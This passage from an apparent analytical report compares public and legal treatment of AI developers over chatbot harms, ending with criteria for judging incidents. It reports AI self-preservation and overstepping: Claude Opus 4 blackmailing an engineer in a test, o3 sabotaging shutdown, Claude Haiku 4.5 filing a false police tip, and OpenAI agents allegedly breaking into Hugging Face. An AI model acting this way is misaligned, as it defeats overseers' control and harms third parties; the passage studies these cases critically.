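Claude's strong results at avoiding harmful replies could explain some of the difference in lawsuits. If Claude had 50 million users and were half as likely as ChatGPT to give a dangerous reply, and lawsuits fell in proportion, the expected number of suits over Claude would be about 0.9 instead of 1.8. The chance of no suits would rise from 16% to 40%.

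There have been far fewer lawsuits over Gemini than over ChatGPT, although Gemini gave more harmful replies in both of the 2026 comparisons that measured them. This may be because most of the deaths in the lawsuits happened in 2025, when many people were using GPT-4o, and Gemini was the most cautious chatbot in RAND's test that year. Tests of 2026 models are weak evidence of how chatbots behaved in the conversations that led to those suits.

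The lack of lawsuits against Grok is harder to explain. In the Singapore study, Grok had serious failures about five times as often as GPT-5.5. If it had 30 million users and faced suits at five times ChatGPT's rate, the expected number would be 5.5, and the chance of none would be about 0.4%. Failures in simulated conversations do not translate directly into deaths or lawsuits, and families often sue many months after a death. Still, the lack of suits is poor evidence that Grok is safe.

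Anthropic's own tests are another reason not to infer safety from a lack of lawsuits. In longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude was much less reliable in August 2025, when the Raines sued OpenAI, than a few months later, and the public heard little about it.

### How much a company discloses

A company that publishes its failures gives journalists more to report. For example, OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among its users let anyone calculate that more than a million people a week were affected. A rival that publishes no estimate may have a similar share of users in distress without attracting the same coverage.

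How a developer is treated can depend on its promises as well as its failures. The states suing OpenAI rely on its public claims about safety, so a consumer protection lawyer would have less basis for suing a company that has said nothing about protecting users. A drawback of such lawsuits is that they give companies a reason to make fewer commitments.

Disclosure explains the wrongful-death suits less well, because families can find the conversations on a relative's phone or laptop whether or not the company publishes anything. Disclosure is more likely to affect coverage of laboratory tests and internal mistakes, which outsiders often cannot discover. Much of the argument about how Anthropic has been treated concerns such tests and mistakes.

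### Is Anthropic let off lightly?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic has never deserved its reputation for safety. She says its policies have focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing technology, including ordinary chatbot errors. In her description, the company used a "veneer of safety" for marketing and dropped it with one of its announcements.

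The history of Claude's safeguards lends some support to Khlaaf's criticism of Anthropic's priorities. The company published its first policy on catastrophic risks in 2023 but did not describe its self-harm classifier and crisis banner until late 2025, after several families had sued its competitors. It may have had other protections earlier. Its recent work is harder to call neglect, because it has published detailed results on suicide and self-harm, and outside tests have found that Claude rarely gives harmful replies. Khlaaf's objection is strongest as a warning that people may assume a company known for preventing one kind of harm is equally good at preventing another.

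A second criticism is that Anthropic warns about the dangers of self-improving AI while trying to build it. In February 2026 the company also dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally in some circumstances.

Neither point is evidence about how Claude replies to people in distress. A company whose chatbot answers suicidal users well could still take unacceptable risks with future systems. Khlaaf's complaint is closer to the opposite case, in which a company is cautious about future systems but careless with current users.

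One small sign that Anthropic is treated favourably comes from the law firm Morgan & Morgan, which told readers that Claude "may have stronger safety systems than some competing chatbots" while seeking clients to sue Anthropic. The firm cited research, so the remark may simply be accurate. Showing that Anthropic is treated more leniently would require a Claude conversation comparable to Adam Raine's that drew a milder public or legal reaction, and no such conversation is public.

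### Is Anthropic penalised for openness?

Anthropic's defenders point to a test the company published in May 2025. Anthropic placed its new model, Claude Opus 4, in a fictional business and gave it access to emails showing that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", and then explained that the scenario was fictional.

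*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Another test, in which Claude reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities, drew complaints about "ratting". Goldman praised Anthropic for publishing its 120-page report but worried that the reaction would lead other companies to disclose less. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a comparable report, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

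Those omissions came before the blackmail story, so the reaction to it cannot have caused them. Companies also continued to disclose problems afterwards. OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Some companies may have withheld other results to avoid bad publicity, but outsiders could not know.

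There is better evidence that Claude became associated with a problem that other models shared. Anthropic later reported that models from across the industry had behaved similarly in its experiments. A year on, the headline of Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* still named no other model. The article reported Anthropic's claim that it had removed the behaviour from newer models. Claude drew this attention partly because Anthropic published the first result about its own product. OpenAI also drew unfavourable coverage. Goldman notes that the research firm Palisade had just reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

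### The false police tip

A later disclosure involved a real police department. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was in an automated exercise, inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. In the submission, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

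Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging into accounts, giving out personal details and sending destructive input, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. The company discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police found that their system had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. The police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

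This output differed from the harmful ones in the lawsuits because no user was involved and nobody acted on what Claude wrote. Euronews' *US police criticise Anthropic after Claude AI submits false information* (2026) adds that the police saw no sign of unauthorised access or compromised data. A false tip could still have wasted investigators' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person, but the spam filter prevented that after Anthropic's safeguards had not.

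The police criticism covers two delays that deserve different amounts of blame. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, which suggests poor monitoring of a model with access to live websites. It then took nine days to tell the police, which is slow for a simple notification, although the company was also examining other cases and contacting other agencies. There is no evidence that it knew about the tip in July and hid it.

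Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact" and omits the organisations' names, partly at their request. The public therefore learned from the police which department was involved and that the delay had angered it. Although the false homicide tip caused no known harm, Anthropic's response was substantial. It said it was changing its training and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

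Anthropic's openness did hurt it here, because the police had not noticed the tip and might never have connected it with the company. But the police objected to the delay rather than the disclosure, and they would probably have applied the same standard to any developer. ABC News also reports that OpenAI's agents allegedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, around the same time. That incident led to a lawsuit. Both the allegation and the consequence were more serious, so the comparison gives little reason to think that Anthropic faced a stricter standard.

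Coverage of another admission was similarly mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* leads with the failure, as most news stories would. It also reports that Anthropic corrected its risk assessment from "very low" to "low", and notes that such corrections are unusual. The correction reflects well on the company, but the headline doesn't mention it.

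### When people expect less

xAI markets Grok as less restricted than its competitors. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compared the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2025. xAI's was the only one without a policy on self-harm or hate speech. None of the four companies named a person responsible for the safe behaviour of its AI.

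The researchers also asked the chatbots how they handle users in distress. Grok 4 replied that it follows a protocol of crisis referrals and supportive language "every single time" the risk is genuine and imminent. Such an account is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible policy whether or not one exists. In the Singapore study, a later version of Grok failed seriously in every conversation where the simulated person was planning suicide.

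Such a result would be a major story about Anthropic, because it would contradict so much of what the company says about itself, but it may seem unsurprising from xAI. Despite those lower expectations, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in 2026 after Grok produced sexualised deepfakes, according to Morgan & Morgan's *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*. Unlike a private conversation about suicide, those images circulated in public, so officials did not need a family to come forward.

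If the public judges each company only against its promises, a developer can lower the standard it is held to by promising nothing. A suicidal user needs the same protection whether they are talking to Grok or Claude. Breaking a promise can be a separate reason to blame a company, for example when a parent relied on it, but a company that promised nothing shouldn't be excused for a dangerous reply.

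### Criteria for judging any developer

The comparison would be fairer if every incident were judged by severity, foreseeability, contribution to the harm, incident rate, and the speed and candour of the response.

Severity covers both what happened and what could easily have happened. A death is worse than a tip that nobody read, but a failure that hurt no one only by luck should not count as harmless if it could injure the next person.

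Foreseeability depends on what the company knew or should have known. A dangerous reply is easier to foresee when the user states their intent directly than when they hide it. Earlier incidents count too, including those at other companies. After August 2025, no major developer could plausibly say it had never considered what long conversations might do to a suicidal teenager.

A chatbot contributes more to the harm when it advises a user against telling a parent, or gives practical information that the user then acts on, than when it replies sympathetically but fails to mention a helpline. The order of the messages matters, so a judgement based on excerpts should be provisional.

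Incident rates should be calculated per relevant conversation where possible, since a per-user rate counts someone who confides in a chatbot every night the same as someone who occasionally uses it to search. A useful rate would be harmful replies per 1,000 conversations in which the user mentions suicide, based on a random sample that outsiders have checked. No developer publishes this. Until one does, a difference of one or two incidents between companies of very different sizes is almost no evidence that their rates differ.

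A company's speed and candour can be judged by how quickly it detects the failure, warns those affected, fixes the cause and releases enough evidence for others to check its account. A company that reports its own mistake deserves more trust than one that waits for a lawsuit, but reporting it should not reduce the blame for the original failure.

Applied to three incidents, the criteria give quite different results:

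| Criterion | Adam Raine and ChatGPT | Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini | Claude's false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death of a 16-year-old | Death of a 36-year-old | No known harm, some potential for it |
| Foreseeability | High, because he stated his intentions | High, if the alleged messages are accurate | Fairly high for a model with access to live forms |
| Contribution | Alleged practical information and advice not to confide in his mother | Alleged instructions within a delusion | Claude wrote the whole tip |
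| Incident rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Speed and candour | New controls within about five weeks of the suit, but transcripts under seal | A brief statement and few public details | 72 days to detect, nine more to notify, then a public report |

On the available evidence, OpenAI and Google face much more serious questions over these deaths than Anthropic does over the tip. The allegations against OpenAI and Google are similar enough to deserve similar scrutiny, although the Raine case has received far more attention. To guard against favouritism, reviewers could apply the first three criteria to a chat log with the names of the company and chatbot removed, and learn the names only when they turn to the company's record and response.
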